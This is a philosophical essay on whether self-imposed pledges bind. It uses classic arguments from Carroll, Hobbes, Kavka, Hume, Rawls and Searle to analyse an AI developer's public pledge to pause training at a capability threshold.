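The best-known regress about following rules comes from Lewis Carroll's *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, published in the journal *Mind* in 1895. The Tortoise accepts two statements from a proof by Euclid: (A) things that are equal to the same thing are equal to each other, and (B) two sides of a certain triangle are equal to the same thing. Achilles wants the Tortoise to accept (Z), that the two sides are equal to each other. The Tortoise first asks him to write down another statement, (C), that if A and B are true, Z must be true. It accepts C but still not Z, so Achilles has to add (D), that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true.

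Achilles protests that Logic would "take you by the throat" and force the Tortoise to accept Z. The Tortoise replies that whatever Logic is good enough to tell it is worth writing down, and this becomes E. When the narrator passes by some months later, Achilles and the Tortoise have reached step 1,001, with several million to come. In *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*, an introduction to Carroll's piece, Abeles and Moktefi (2017) record that nobody replied to it in his lifetime, though it is now a classic.

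According to Engel (2005), in *Dummett, Achilles and the tortoise*, the usual moral is that premises, which we reason from, differ from rules of inference, which we follow when we reason. Achilles keeps turning the rule into another premise, which gives the Tortoise more to reason from but does not take the step to Z. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle drew the related lesson that knowing how to reason is a practical ability, not knowledge of another proposition.

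Arden's managers could behave in a similar way. They agree that they pledged to pause at X and that their model has reached X. When told to pause, they ask for another pledge, to pause whenever they have pledged to pause and the condition is met. They sign it and keep training. The new pledge can't help, because acting on it takes the same readiness to follow a rule that they failed to show with C0. If they had that readiness, C0 would have been enough.

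The analogy has limits. A and B already entail Z without Achilles' additions, whereas the justification regress puts in doubt whether C0 creates any duty at all. Carroll's dialogue is therefore good evidence that a pledge to keep pledges cannot be what gives pledges their force, but it does not show that C0 has any force. The dialogue also has no counterpart to C1's usefulness against amendment, because the Tortoise has no power to change Euclid's argument. Finally, Achilles' extra premises make his argument no stronger, but if Arden repeats C0 to a government that had not heard it before, that government may gain a claim against Arden.

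The analogy fits best when applied to motivation. Engel separates whether it is reasonable to believe Z from what would move anyone to believe it, and discusses a practical version by Simon Blackburn. In it, someone who prefers lettuce to souvlaki has to choose now. However many premises we add about how right or rational that preference is, the person may still not choose the lettuce. Blackburn concludes that deliberation can end in a decision only with the help of something that fact and reason do not control. Arden's managers could likewise agree with every argument for pausing and still not pause.

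Arden might try to end the series with a single pledge that covers itself, replacing C1 with C1\*: "Arden will not weaken C0 or this pledge." Simchen (2023), in *Rules and Self-Citation*, tries a similar device on the Tortoise, adding a premise stating that the conclusion follows from all the premises, including this one. If the Tortoise accepts this premise but denies that the conclusion follows from the full list, it both accepts and rejects the same statement. A sceptic can reply that accepting a rule as true is different from living by it. Simchen finds this reply unsatisfactory because accepting that a licence is in force is the same as treating the conduct as licensed.

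The sceptic's reply seems stronger when it concerns pledges, because a pledge, unlike a licence, makes a demand, and people often acknowledge demands that they do not meet. Arden cannot withdraw C1\* without breaching it, so C1\* does in one sentence what an endless stack of pledges against repeal was meant to do. But it cannot make that breach matter to anyone who doubts that Arden's pledges have any force.

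### What an answer must do

Anyone who thinks that Arden is bound can name a ground that is not a pledge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy groups the main candidates as a power to bind oneself, which people have because having it is valuable; a shared practice of promising; the expectations that a promise creates; and a joint commitment between the parties. An account of this kind can easily rely on another pledge by accident. Prichard (2002), for example, traces the force of each promise to a prior general promise, and so has to explain why that promise doesn't need a ground too.

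The alternative is to show that a circle can support itself. A defender has to explain why all its members bind together, not just show that they could, because in a circle like Arden and Brock's they could equally well all fail to bind.

Either kind of answer may also stop one regress but not another. For instance, a shared practice might explain why Arden must keep C0 while it stands, yet still allow Arden to repeal it tomorrow.

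## The view that no one can bind themselves

Arden could repeal C0 on Monday and train past the threshold on Tuesday because it wrote C0 itself. Thomas Hobbes thought that a rule never binds someone who has this power over it. In Part II of *Leviathan* (1651), he argues that a sovereign, the person or assembly that makes a country's laws, does not have to obey them. The sovereign can repeal any law that troubles him, and Hobbes reasons that anyone who can be free whenever he likes is free already. He applies the same reasoning to everyone else. Whoever can bind can also release, so "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound".

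Hobbes's argument is about obligation, not weak will. Even if a sovereign obeyed his own laws all his life, Hobbes would deny that he had to. Hobbes also thinks that a judge who has decided a case wrongly is obliged to decide the next one differently, because "No mans error becomes his own Law". By similar reasoning, a developer that came to regard its pledge as a mistake would have no duty to keep it just because the pledge was its own.

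A pledge binds a developer only as firmly as min(*E*, *A*, *B*), the loss from the least damaging way out. Hobbes's sovereign loses nothing by amending the rule, so *A* is zero, and the minimum is therefore zero however severe the penalty for breach. Hobbes draws the stronger conclusion that the sovereign is under no obligation at all, and his critics have mostly attacked that claim.

### The paradox of duties to oneself

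Marcus Singer gave the argument its modern form in 1959, as a puzzle about morality instead of law. Muñoz, in *The Paradox of Duties to Oneself*, sets out Singer's three premises, which are roughly these:

1. If A has a duty to B, then B has a right against A.
2. If B has a right against A, B can give it up and so release A.
3. No one can release themselves from an obligation.

If A and B are the same person, premises 1 and 2 imply that this person can release themselves, which contradicts premise 3. Singer concluded that there are no duties to oneself. On his view, people who say they have promised themselves something are only expressing their determination to do it.

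The puzzle concerns duties that we owe *to* ourselves, which differ from duties that are only about ourselves. If you promise a friend to stop smoking, the duty is about your own body, but you owe it to the friend, and only the friend can release you from it. Similarly, the fact that a developer's pledge is about its own training doesn't settle whom the developer owes it to.

Immanuel Kant noticed the puzzle long before Singer. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Obligations to Oneself*, he thought that without duties to oneself there would be no duties at all, so he could not accept the conclusion. He kept premise 3 but denied that the self that binds is, in the relevant sense, the self that is bound. On his view, reason lays down the law for another part of the mind, the faculty of choice. The *Notes* question whether binding oneself requires two selves, since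 people can pinch themselves without being two people.

Later Kantians usually reject premise 1 or premise 2. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Obligations to Oneself* explains, they hold that duties of self-respect are unlike debts or contracts because there is nothing for anyone to waive. This is the most popular reply to Singer. Muñoz objects that a duty nobody could demand or enforce is more like moral advice. Even if the Kantians are right about self-respect, their reply offers little help with Arden's pledge, which exists only because Arden announced it and so looks much more like a contract.

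Daniel Kading, an early critic, attacked premise 2 with cases in which the holder of a right cannot give it up. A promisee may have died, may have promised never to grant a release, or may have given the power of release to somebody else. Arden could imitate the last two. But a promise to itself never to release itself is C1, which leads to the regress. Giving the power to an outsider is more likely to work, because Arden would then no longer be bound to itself alone.

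Rosati (2011), in *The Importance of Self-Promises*, denies premise 3. If you promise to help a friend move house, the friend can release you at any time, but you are obliged to help until they do. Rosati holds that the same is true of a promise to oneself. She thinks the real difficulty is telling a release from a breach when one person is responsible for both, though she believes it can be done.

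A company has an advantage here because it can publish a dated amendment. Anthropic disclosed in 2024 that it had replaced some of its tests without amending its policy, and counted this as a possible lapse. If Hobbes were right, Anthropic could not have fallen short of a policy it was free to rewrite.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen made the same reply to Hobbes. If the sovereign's law covers everyone, it covers the sovereign until he repeals it. His power to repeal it means, for example, that he can't complain about being unfree, but it doesn't make him free already. Muñoz argues that logic doesn't help Hobbes either. Hobbes needs the principle that if you may make an act permissible, the act is permissible already, which logicians write as ◊◊*p* → ◊*p*. Suppose the law forbids baking birthday cakes but exempts anyone who petitions. You may petition, but until you do, baking is still illegal.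 Likewise, Arden may repeal C0, but until it does, training past X violates C0.

This seems to refute Hobbes's stronger claim but, as Muñoz concedes, it does much less to answer the practical worry behind it. If the law forbids littering, the sovereign may have a reason not to break it, but the law gives him no reason not to repeal it and then litter. Muñoz concludes that a duty you can easily waive gives you no reason to comply, only a reason not to violate it without waiving it first.

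He still counts it as a duty, because some duties to other people work the same way. Suppose you have promised to pick up a friend from the airport, and you know the friend would gladly let you off if you called. On Muñoz's view, the promise gives you a reason not to leave your friend waiting, but no reason to drive there. He relies on the principle, which he calls Stability, that the force of a reason against doing something cannot depend on your not doing it. C0 therefore gives Arden a reason not to train past X while C0 stands, but no reason not to repeal C0, which is less than anyone who relied on C0 was hoping for.

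Schaab, in *Binding Oneself*, also denies premise 3 but rejects this concession. We blame people who violate their duties, and it makes no sense to blame somebody who had sufficient reason for what they did. So a duty that gives no reason to comply is hardly a duty. In Schaab's example, a painter called Francis destroys his masterpiece because his brother has ridiculed it, and afterwards blames himself. If deciding to destroy the painting had released him from any duty to spare it, his self-blame would be hard to understand. Schaab adds that failing to turn up doesn't end the airport promise unless you ring first.

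Schaab's own solution is that releasing yourself is difficult. He borrows a comparison from Yuliya Kanygina between a medical student who injects himself with an experimental drug in a fit of bravado and a leading scientist who does so after weighing the risks. Only the scientist has released herself from a duty not to harm herself. Schaab also thinks that a release must come from the right perspective. Someone who owes it to herself as a philosopher to finish a paper can't release herself from that duty because she wants to play video games.

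Schaab's main opponent, Paul Schofield, compares a person with a duty of this kind to a detainee who holds the keys to her own handcuffs. Schaab replies that keys are much easier to use, and that even a detainee with keys is under some restraint.

Schaab's account may suit companies better than individuals, because in a company the different perspectives belong to different people and the amendment clause determines whose perspectives count. If repealing C0 required the considered agreement of Arden's safety staff, a hurried decision by its sales managers to match a rival's launch would not be a release. At OpenAI, where the leadership decides after an internal group has reviewed a change, almost any decision would be a release. Schaab gives a reason to think that *A* can be above zero even for somebody bound only to themselves, but how far above depends on the clause and on the people who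 apply it.

### Ropes and rules

When Anthropic's staff spoke of binding the company to the mast, they were alluding to Homer's Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song without being lured to his death. He stopped his crew's ears with wax and ordered them to tie him to the mast and tighten the ropes if he begged to be freed. Jon Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, made this the standard example of self-binding in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). Elster defines self-binding as doing something now to make it more likely that one will act in a certain way later. He also requires the earlier act to set off a causal process in the outside world, so a decision to decide in a certain way does not qualify, and a silent promise to oneself doesn't seem to either.

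Elster at first treated constitutions as a way for societies to bind themselves, as Ulysses did. In *Ulysses Unbound* (2000) he largely withdrew the comparison, partly because the people who write constitutions are usually trying to restrain others, such as their opponents, their successors or a future government. He also noted that a person can have somebody else enforce a restraint, but a society has nobody outside it to do so, apart from a few international bodies. The rules that a body writes for itself therefore mostly bind other people, unlike physical restraints, which bind the person who arranges them.

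By this standard, a few of the measures a company can take do resemble ropes. Arden could decline to buy the chips that a larger training run would need. It could delete the weights of a dangerous model, or encrypt them and give an outsider part of the key. Each measure removes an option that Arden could recover only with time, money or someone else's consent.

If Arden posted a bond against training past X, it could still do so, but it would forfeit the money. A trust with a veto would stop Arden only if the trustees followed its earlier instruction over a later one, as Ulysses' crew did. Anthropic's board must consult the company's trust before changing the scaling policy, but the board makes the decision, so the trust can only advise against a change. The text of a policy on a company's website does not by itself prevent the company from doing anything.

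An irreversible restraint could also stop Arden from doing something it ought to do, and Arden cannot know in advance whether that will happen or when the danger will be over. Ulysses knew that his ship would soon be past the Sirens, and he lost little by staying tied up until then. Karnofsky doubts that anyone can specify in advance when a lone pause would be right, which is a reason to avoid such restraints. It would be convenient if a rational company could simply make a plan and stick to it without them.

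### The toxin puzzle

*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) gives a famous reason to think that no one can bind themselves. An eccentric billionaire offers you a toxin that would make you painfully ill for a day but do no lasting harm. He will pay you one million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that you trust completely will check your intention, and if you pass, the money will be in your account by 10 a.m. You don't have to drink the toxin to keep the money.

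Most people would accept a day's illness for a million dollars. The difficulty is that by tomorrow afternoon you will either have the money or not, and drinking won't change that. You will have a good reason not to drink and no reason to drink. You can see this tonight, so you expect not to drink, and a person who plans to change their mind in the morning does not intend to drink in the afternoon. It seems that you cannot earn the money, even though you only have to form a simple intention.

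Kavka rules out the obvious ways round this by having the billionaire's contract forbid hypnosis and any arrangement that gives you a separate reason to drink. You can't, for example, promise to drink to someone who would never release you, sign away all your assets to your least favourite political party if you don't drink, or hire a hitman to kill you if you don't. Kavka adds that a promise to yourself might help if you took pride in never releasing yourself from one, but he assumes that you don't.

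On his account, intentions are dispositions to act, based on reasons for acting, rather than orders we give ourselves, and we can no more intend whatever we like than believe whatever we like. *So why can’t you intend to drink the toxin?* also looks for the obstacle mainly in what an intention is, before turning to rationality. The philosophers David Gauthier and Edward McClennen, by contrast, have defended carrying out plans of this kind.

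A pledge can have the same structure. Suppose a sincere pledge to pause at X brings Arden trust worth 10 units today, in the form of recruits, customers and patient regulators. Suppose also that Arden is sure to reach X, and that pausing there will lose it 4 units. Pledging and pausing leaves Arden 6 units better off than doing neither. But when Arden reaches X, it already has the 10 units, and pausing can only lose it 4. If it then considers only the future, it will keep training. If Arden can foresee this, it can publish the pledge but cannot sincerely intend to pause.

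It may well publish them, because the public has no brain scanner. Wapner (2024) examines a version of the puzzle in which the test of intention can be wrong, and puts the accuracy of current lie detection at roughly 0.70 to 0.80 for both true and false statements. If the public judged Arden's pledge with an accuracy of 0.75, a sincere pledge would earn 7.5 on average and cost 4, for a net gain of 3.5. An insincere pledge would earn 2.5 and cost nothing. At 0.70, both would net 3. If the public could only guess, a sincere pledge would net 1 and an insincere one 5. Even a developer that could choose its intentions freely would therefore have little reason to be sincere unless outsiders were fairly good at distinguishing sincere pledges from insincere ones.

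Trust also differs from a bank transfer because people can later withdraw some of it. If Arden would lose more than 4 in future trust by breaking the pledge, it has an ordinary reason to pause and the puzzle disappears. Kavka's contract rules out this kind of incentive, but nothing rules it out for a developer. The puzzle applies fully only to benefits that, like Kavka's million dollars, nobody can take back, such as years of work that recruits have already given Arden or a bill that a legislature has already dropped because of the pledge.

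### Sticking to a plan

In *Assure and Threaten*, Gauthier (1994) holds that the right way to deliberate is whichever way makes your life go best, which need not mean choosing the best action at every moment. He rejects the natural assumption that if you want your life to go as well as possible, you should choose each action by its effects on how your life goes. MacIntosh (2013), in *Assuring, Threatening*, lists the conditions that result from Gauthier's view: it is rational to intend an action only if you can expect that doing it will be rational, and it is never rational to act on an intention if you expect this to leave you worse off than if you had never formed it.

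Gauthier compares carrying out a plan with never having made it, so benefits already received count. A person who intends to drink the toxin and then drinks it gets a million dollars and a day's illness, which is better than never having formed the intention. Gauthier can therefore hold that drinking is rational, and that a person who knows this can form the intention and collect the money. Similarly, Arden should pause even though it loses 4 by doing so, because it will still be 6 better off than if it had never planned to pause.

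But if the pause turned out to cost 12, Arden would end up 2 worse off than if it had never pledged, and Gauthier would not tell it to go on. On his theory, every pledge has an escape clause, which would excuse Arden from the kind of long and ruinous pause that is hardest to secure in any other way. The clause would remain even if Arden aimed at the good of the world instead of its own, as Gauthier allows a person might, because a developer with that aim might expect a lone pause to leave the world worse off than if the developer had never pledged.

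McClennen calls the ability to carry out such plans "resolute choice". He contrasts it with sophisticated choice, in which you predict what you will want later and adopt only plans you will still want to carry out. A sophisticated person turns down the billionaire or, where the rules allow it, pays for ropes, while a resolute person gets the money without ropes. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* (2009) notes that McClennen regards the case as a coordination problem between the self who plans and the self who has to act.

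The opposing view is that only present reasons count. When the time comes to drink the toxin, you can agree that it was excellent to be the sort of person who would drink it, and still ask what you would gain by drinking it now. *On the Rationalist Solution* argues that Gauthier's side must show that the reason to drink outweighs all the reasons to refrain, not just that there is some reason to drink. Course notes published by MIT OpenCourseWare raise a different objection, that people who rank their options as they did when they made the plan seem to leave themselves too little agency when they act, like a machine locked into its programme.

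Perhaps the intention itself could supply the missing reason. Mintoff (2002), in *How Can Intentions Make Actions Rational?*, discusses Robert Audi's account, on which someone who forms an intention to mow your lawn thereby comes to want to mow it more than anything else. That desire would be a present reason to mow it. Mintoff doubts that intentions reduce to desires and beliefs in this way. Something similar might happen more slowly in an organisation. If Arden hired people to prepare for a pause and promoted those who took it seriously, it would have more present reasons to pause by the time it reached X.

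McClennen's proposal is harder to apply to a company than to a person. The managers who have to pause may not be the ones who made the pledge, and may have gained nothing from it. The proposal would then work only if they cared about what the company gained before they arrived.

### When to reconsider

Michael Bratman takes a position between these two, starting from what plans are for. In *Toxin, Temptation, and the Stability of Intention* (2009), he observes that people settle on partial plans in advance, fill them in over time, and use them to organise their own lives and coordinate with others. Plans would be useless for these purposes if we reconsidered them every hour.

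In *Planning and the Stability of Intention*, Bratman argues that it is rational for intentions to resist reconsideration. Often this resistance comes from good habits about when to reconsider, rather than from a decision to leave a plan alone. Such a habit can be worth having even if it occasionally keeps us on a plan we would have done better to drop. Bratman limits the argument to avoid what J. J. C. Smart called "rule-worship", following a rule even when you can see that breaking it would do more good.

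Habit doesn't help once a person has reopened the question. For these cases Bratman proposes a "no regret" condition, which the MIT OpenCourseWare notes state in two parts: if you stuck to the plan, you would be glad at the end, and if you didn't, you would regret it. Someone who has resolved not to drink before an early flight will probably meet both parts. Someone who drinks the toxin will be ill, will gain no money by drinking it, and will wish they hadn't. So Bratman can reject drinking the toxin and still defend sticking to a plan despite temptation. Hinchman (2017), in *What on Earth Was I Thinking*, agrees that later regret matters but means specifically the regret of having trusted one's own earlier intention.

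Much of the disagreement about pausing concerns whether a pause is more like drinking the toxin or going to bed early. If Arden would look back and see that the danger was real and that it had used the pause to build safeguards, its wish to keep training is a temptation. If it would see a wasted year in which Brock built the same model, pausing is like drinking the toxin. Karnofsky expects that a lone pause would have turned out like the second case. The condition also leaves open when to look back, and a pause that seemed pointless on the day it ended might look wise ten years later.

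Holton (2009) distinguishes two principles in *Strength of Will*. The weaker one forbids you to form an intention if you believe that, when the time comes, you *should* reconsider and revise it. The stronger one forbids you to form it if you believe that you would rationally revise it *if* you reconsidered. Suppose Arden expects that it would repeal C0 if it reconsidered the pledge once it reached X. The stronger principle rules out the pledge, but the weaker one allows it as long as Arden has good reason not to reconsider.

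A company might expect its judgment to be worst when it reaches the threshold, which would give it a reason not to revise its pledge then. In *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Liberman quotes Holton's remark that temptation often works "by corrupting one's judgement" and not only by overcoming it. Karnofsky described this sort of pressure at Anthropic.

Safety frameworks tend to do the reverse, because they provide for updates. Regular review keeps a policy from going stale, but it also guarantees that the pledge will be reconsidered. One compromise would be to reopen a pledge only when something happens that the developer did not foresee. Thomas Hill, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses, thinks unanticipated information can justify releasing oneself from a self-promise. A model reaching X would not count, because C0 was written for that event. Pressure from rivals would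 not count either, because METR warned about it in 2023. A discovery that no single company could build the required safeguards might count.

### Internal policies and public pledges

Suppose Arden's leaders adopt C0 as an internal rule, tell nobody outside the company and keep the power to repeal it. Hobbes is then nearly right about them. They are bound until they repeal the rule, as Cohen would insist, but this matters very little if they can repeal it in a short meeting.

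The rule can still bind Arden's employees. Jean-Jacques Rousseau accepted the legal maxim that commitments to oneself do not bind. He held that citizens could owe duties to the sovereign people because each citizen is only a part of that body, but that the sovereign as a whole could owe itself nothing. Likewise, an Arden engineer who trains past X without permission has broken a rule, while the leaders who repeal it have not. C0 therefore offers real protection against careless or disobedient staff, but poor protection against the leaders, whom a pledge to pause is chiefly meant to restrain.

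Hobbes's conclusion, however, applies only to a person who is bound to himself "onely". Arden published C0 so that recruits, customers and governments would read it and rely on it. If any of them gained a right to have Arden keep it, only they can release Arden from it, and Arden cannot free itself by rewriting the document.

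## The view that a prior promise or a shared practice does the binding

If Arden's readers gained a right to have C0 kept, something turned Arden's words into a duty. H. A. Prichard, an Oxford philosopher, could not see how words alone could do this. In "The Obligation to Keep a Promise", an essay from about 1940, he observed that promising to do something seems to create an obligation to do it, yet an obligation does not seem to be something anyone can create. *H.A. Prichard on promising*, an unsigned summary of the essay, notes that he hardly defended this second claim, beyond comparing the fact that someone has an obligation to a mathematical fact, which nobody can make true by announcing it.

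But we do create obligations indirectly. If you hurt someone's feelings, you ought to try to make them feel better, and if you become a parent, you ought to care for your child. In each case you bring about an ordinary fact, and you have an obligation because of that fact and a principle that already applied to you. So Prichard looked for an ordinary fact that a promise brings about. He rejected the promisor's resolve to act. He also rejected the promisee's expectation, because using it to explain the duty would be circular.

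Suppose you once made a general promise, G, never to say "I promise to do X" to anyone unless you went on to do X. If you now say "I promise to drive you to the airport", you directly produce only sounds, but you can keep G only by driving. G therefore explains how a promise can create an obligation indirectly.

But G is also a promise, and nothing yet explains why it binds. It is also unclear how anyone could have made it, since, as *H.A. Prichard on promising* explains, the person making G has not yet agreed to use any sounds in this special way. Prichard concluded that something like a general promise must lie behind our particular ones, even if it is not really a promise and nobody ever put it into words. He offered this as a starting point for further work. Rawls (1999), in *A Theory of Justice*, restates the question Prichard left open, asking what it is that "looks much like an agreement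 to keep agreements" but cannot be one.

Of the main theories of promising, this one comes closest to basing all promises on a meta-commitment. But G does a different job from Arden's C1 and C2. Those pledges protect C0 from repeal, and Arden can write them at any time. G has to exist before anyone promises anything, because it makes the words count as a promise. Drake Thomas said Anthropic never had secret footnotes about meta-commitments. If Prichard is right, such footnotes could not have supplied what was missing, because they too would have needed something like G.

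### Hume's circle

David Hume had found a similar difficulty two centuries earlier. In *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, he asks which act of the mind could make a promise binding. It can't be a resolution, because resolving alone obliges nobody. It can't be a desire, because we can promise to do things we openly dislike. Nor can it be willing the promised act, because that act lies in the future and the will affects only the present. That leaves only willing the obligation.

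Hume thinks it is absurd that we could create an obligation by willing it. On his theory, obligations depend on how we feel about actions, and nobody can change those feelings by deciding to. He has another argument for people who think morality consists of relations between things. On their view, a new obligation requires a new relation. If willing the obligation were enough to produce the relation, we would have to will our own act of willing, which would again need something to will, and so on "in infinitum". This regress arises within a single promise, even without a second promise to keep the first.

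Hume's best-known argument starts from the claim that no action can be a duty unless human nature supplies some motive for it other than the sense of duty, because a sense of duty presupposes that the duty already exists. Parents, for example, have a natural inclination to care for their children as well as a duty to do so, and our humanity moves us to relieve suffering even if we never think about obligation. But Hume says we would feel no inclination to keep promises if we thought they carried no obligation. The sense of duty therefore seems to be the only motive for keeping a promise, yet keeping it can't be a duty unless there is another motive.

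One can escape this circle by denying that every duty needs its own motive in human nature, as Prichard would have done. *Underivative Duty* (Hurka, 2010) explains that Prichard held that truths about what we morally ought to do are not derived from any other kind of truth, including truths about human nature. Hume keeps the requirement and looks for a motive that people could acquire.

Hume traces promises to self-interest, using the example of two farmers. Your corn is ripe today and mine will be ripe tomorrow, so we would both gain if I helped you today and you helped me tomorrow. But I have no particular affection for you and don't expect gratitude, so I leave you to work alone, you do the same, and we both lose our harvests. To prevent this, he argues, people invented a form of words. Anyone who uses it and then fails to perform faces "the penalty of never being trusted again". Everyone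 soon learns from experience that they do better when people keep their word. Interest is therefore the "first obligation" to keep promises, and moral feeling comes later, with the help of education and politicians.

Hume's convention can play the same role as G without being a promise. People only have to see that they benefit from the arrangement and let others know that they see it, without promising one another to honour promises.

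Hume supports this account by pointing to odd features of promises. A person who gives their word while secretly intending to break it is bound, but somebody who is obviously joking is not. A wounded man who promises to pay a surgeon owes the money, while a man who promises to pay a robber does not, although both promise out of fear. Hume thinks these rules make good sense if people designed promising for their own convenience, but little sense if an act of will creates the obligation.

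Hume's treatment of hidden intentions bears on the dispute about whether Anthropic's pledge to pause carried the condition "unless we publicly change our mind first". On his account, that condition would not count if Anthropic had kept it to itself. Open signs do count, and they include the published power to revise as well as the pledge's bold type and the employees' assurances. Under Hume's test, the question is what readers could reasonably take all these signs together to mean, which is probably the right question.

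### Players and rule-makers

The philosopher W. D. Ross raised a well-known difficulty for the idea that, because the convention of promising serves everyone's interest, each of us should keep a promise only when doing so serves that interest. Suppose a son makes his dying father a promise about the family estate, and nobody else knows of it. Breaking the promise would not damage the convention, because nobody would find out, but most people think the son is still bound.

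John Rawls answered this in a 1955 article, "Two Concepts of Rules". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he distinguished rules of thumb, such as advice on writing well, from rules that define a practice, such as the rules of baseball. A writer may drop a rule of thumb whenever it gives a bad result. A batter who has had three strikes can't ask for a fourth on the grounds that the game would be better for it. He may have a good case for changing the rules, but he has to make it as a reformer, and the current rules apply to him until they are changed.

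Rawls held that promising is a practice of this kind. We can justify having the practice by its good effects, but someone who has promised can't justify breaking a particular promise the same way. The practice exists so that people can give up the freedom to do whatever seems best at the time, which lets others plan around them. It may excuse someone when keeping the promise would have had extremely severe consequences, but not merely because breaking it was better on the whole, so the son can't use his father's silence as a reason to reconsider.

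If Anthropic's pledge to pause was a promise, Rawls's distinction counts against one common defence of dropping it. Karnofsky's view that a lone pause would have been unwise is an argument about what was best on the whole, which for Rawls doesn't excuse breaking a promise. Karnofsky also argued that a lone pause could have left the world less safe, which might qualify as an excuse if the harm were severe enough. But he was mainly defending a change of rules, and arguments about what is best are the right kind for that purpose. Anthropic, however, was both bound by the rule and able to change it, and Rawls's distinction doesn't settle whether a company in that position may change a rule that is about to constrain it.

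The distinction also does not explain why anyone is morally obliged to follow a practice's rules. In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls addresses this by separating the *rule of promising* from the *principle of fidelity*. The rule is that a person who says "I promise to do X" in the appropriate circumstances is to do X, unless certain excuses apply. Like a rule of baseball, it has no moral force of its own. The principle of fidelity is the moral principle that people ought to keep promises they have made under a just practice.

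The duty to keep promises follows from a more general *principle of fairness*, which requires people to do their part under an institution's rules if the institution is just and they have voluntarily accepted its benefits or used its opportunities. Someone who makes a promise uses the practice of promising to get something, usually another person's cooperation. Other people's restraint makes this possible, so someone who promises and then refuses to keep the promise takes advantage of them.

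Rawls presents this as the answer to Prichard. On his account, what looked like an earlier agreement to keep agreements is a just practice of promising together with the principle of fairness. He supports the principle by arguing that people would agree to it if they were choosing the basic terms of their society from a fair starting point. This agreement is hypothetical, so it cannot bind anyone in the way a promise does, and Rawls does not use it that way. He uses it to show that the principle is sound, and he allows that another theory might support the principle differently. If Rawls is right, the series stops at a moral principle, and premise 3 of the regress argument, that only another pledge can give a pledge its force, is false.

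### Searle's five dollars

John Searle, an American philosopher of language, thought he could derive the duty to keep a promise without the moral principle. In a 1964 article he started from the plain fact that Jones said to Smith, "I hereby promise to pay you five dollars". In the right conditions, saying this means that Jones promised to pay. To promise is to place oneself under an obligation, so Jones placed himself under one. Other things being equal, he is then under an obligation, and so, other things being equal, he ought to pay. Grünberg, who sets out these steps, notes that Searle accepted that deciding whether other things are equal frequently involves value judgements.

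The argument depends on what Searle called constitutive rules. Traffic rules regulate driving, which people could do without them, but nobody could castle or checkmate without the rules of chess. Searle held that promising is like chess in this respect, and that its rules make taking on an obligation part of what a promise is. According to Hindriks, Searle concluded that the obligation comes from the institution of promising rather than from moral principles, as many believe.

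Hare (1964), in *The Promising Game*, replied that the argument works only for people who already accept the institution of promising. To accept the rule that people ought to do what they have promised is to take a moral position, even though the rule looks like a definition. Someone can describe a practice accurately without accepting its rules. A historian can report that, under the code of duelling, a gentleman who received a proper challenge was obliged to fight. It doesn't follow that he ought to have fought, and the historian may think the custom was barbaric.

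Hare seems to have the stronger argument. *The Varieties of Normativity*, an essay on social institutions, similarly argues that Searle derives only a "humble" kind of "ought", very different from the one that has occupied moral philosophers. Rawls also denies that moral requirements follow from the existence of an institution alone. Searle's argument is still useful because it shows that if Arden has publicly said "we promise to pause", and the ordinary conditions hold, it can't claim that it made a promise but took on no obligation under the practice of promising. It can only deny that the practice has authority over it, and few companies would want to do that publicly.

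### Is a practice a good place to stop?

The regress starts again if the question of why we should follow the practice has no better answer than the question of why we should keep promises. Hume's answer, that following it is in our interest, does stop the regress, but it weakens whenever breaking a promise would serve our interest better. Rawls's answer is that it would be unfair not to follow it. A sceptic can then ask why we should be fair. Prichard thought questions like this were a mistake. As Hurka summarises his argument, if you ask why you ought to do what you morally ought to do, the only possible answer is that you morally ought to.

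That reply protects Rawls from the sceptic, but it also allows a rival view. If some duties need no further ground, perhaps keeping promises is one of them. Ross believed so, and Prichard held a similar view for much of his career. Hurka shows that Prichard often objected that a theory could reach the right verdict for the wrong reason. Prichard thought that if we were asked whether we ought to pay a debt because something good will come of it, we would immediately answer no. One could test the appeal to fairness in the same way. When you drive your friend to the airport, your reason is surely that you told your friend you would, not that you have benefited from the practice of promising. The practice may still explain how your words got their meaning, but it looks less like the reason you are obliged.

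A related objection is that the practice view is wrong about who the victim is. If breaking a promise is wrong because it exploits a valuable practice, everyone who supports the practice has the same complaint. Zhang (2015), in *Promissory Obligation and Its Structure of Justification*, points out that we owe our apology mainly to the promisee, who can say "you wronged *me*" and not just "you did something wrong". A defender could add to the practice a rule that a breach wrongs the promisee in particular. Zhang calls this ad hoc and argues that the value of the practice gives no reason to prefer such a rule, because the practice would be just as safe if breaches wronged everybody equally.

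The practice view seems able to explain why breaking a promise wrongs the promisee in particular. Promises exist to reassure one person, often somebody who has to act first, and that person will be more reassured if they control the claim. They also know best whether the promisor has performed, have most reason to complain, and are the natural person to grant a release when plans change. A practice that gave the claim to everybody would make releases almost impossible to obtain. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another explanation, by Niko Kolodny and R. Jay Wallace, that combines two principles: the obligation exists because of the practice, and breaking it wrongs the promisee because it disappoints their trust. Kolodny and Wallace borrow from T. M. Scanlon's rival account, which bases promising on the expectations we lead others to form.

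The idea that a breach might wrong many people is less strange among AI developers. If Arden drops its pledge when keeping it becomes inconvenient, readers will probably trust Brock's pledge less, even if Brock has kept it. Brock then has its own complaint, which tends to be left out of theories that focus only on the promisee.

Scanlon also uses an example to argue that promises can bind without a shared practice. Two hunters with no shared customs stand on opposite banks of a river, and each one's weapon has landed on the other's side. The first hunter leads the second to expect that if he throws the first's weapon back, he will get his own in return. The second hunter throws it, and the first walks away without returning the second's. Zhang thinks this is wrong in the same way as breaking a promise.

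Defenders of the practice view can accept that the hunter did wrong and call it deceit, or taking unfair advantage. But this is less convincing if he meant to throw the weapon back and later changed his mind. They can also ask why the other hunter believed him. Without a practice, the other hunter could not reason that people who make such signs usually keep their word. Nor could he rely on the first hunter's obligation, since that was supposed to arise only once he trusted him. Kolodny and Wallace press this point against Scanlon. It doesn't excuse the first hunter, but it suggests that assurances between strangers will rarely work without some shared custom.

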